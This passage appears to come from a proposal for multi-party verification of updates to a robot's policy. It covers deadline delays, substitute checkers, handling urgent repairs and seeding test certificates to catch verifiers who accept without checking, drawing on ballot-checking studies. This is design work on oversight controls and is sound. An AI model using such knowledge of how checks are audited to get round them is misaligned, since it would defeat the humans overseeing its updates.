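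The stricter rule makes delays more likely. If each of twelve parties independently has a 90% chance of responding by the deadline, all twelve respond only 28% of the time. A party could also refuse to respond to win concessions. The parties can limit both problems by naming a substitute checker in advance to run the check if a party misses the deadline. Urgent repairs need a separate rule, because a delay could leave a dangerous policy running. One option is to stop the robot until the checks on the repair are complete.

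Kortum et al. (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, altered participants' ballots and then required them to look for changes. The participants made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests, a far better result than in the Michigan study, although they knew to look for changes and had a list of their intended choices. Compulsory checking probably works best when people also know what a fault would look like.

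A party in a hurry may still report an acceptance without running the verifier. To discourage this, an organiser independent of the developer could occasionally send each party a deliberately faulty certificate, as Bernhard and colleagues did with ballots, and count the party's other acceptances only if it rejects the faulty one. The developer must not be able to use a test certificate to install anything, so the organiser would have to record in advance, in a sealed file, which certificates are tests.
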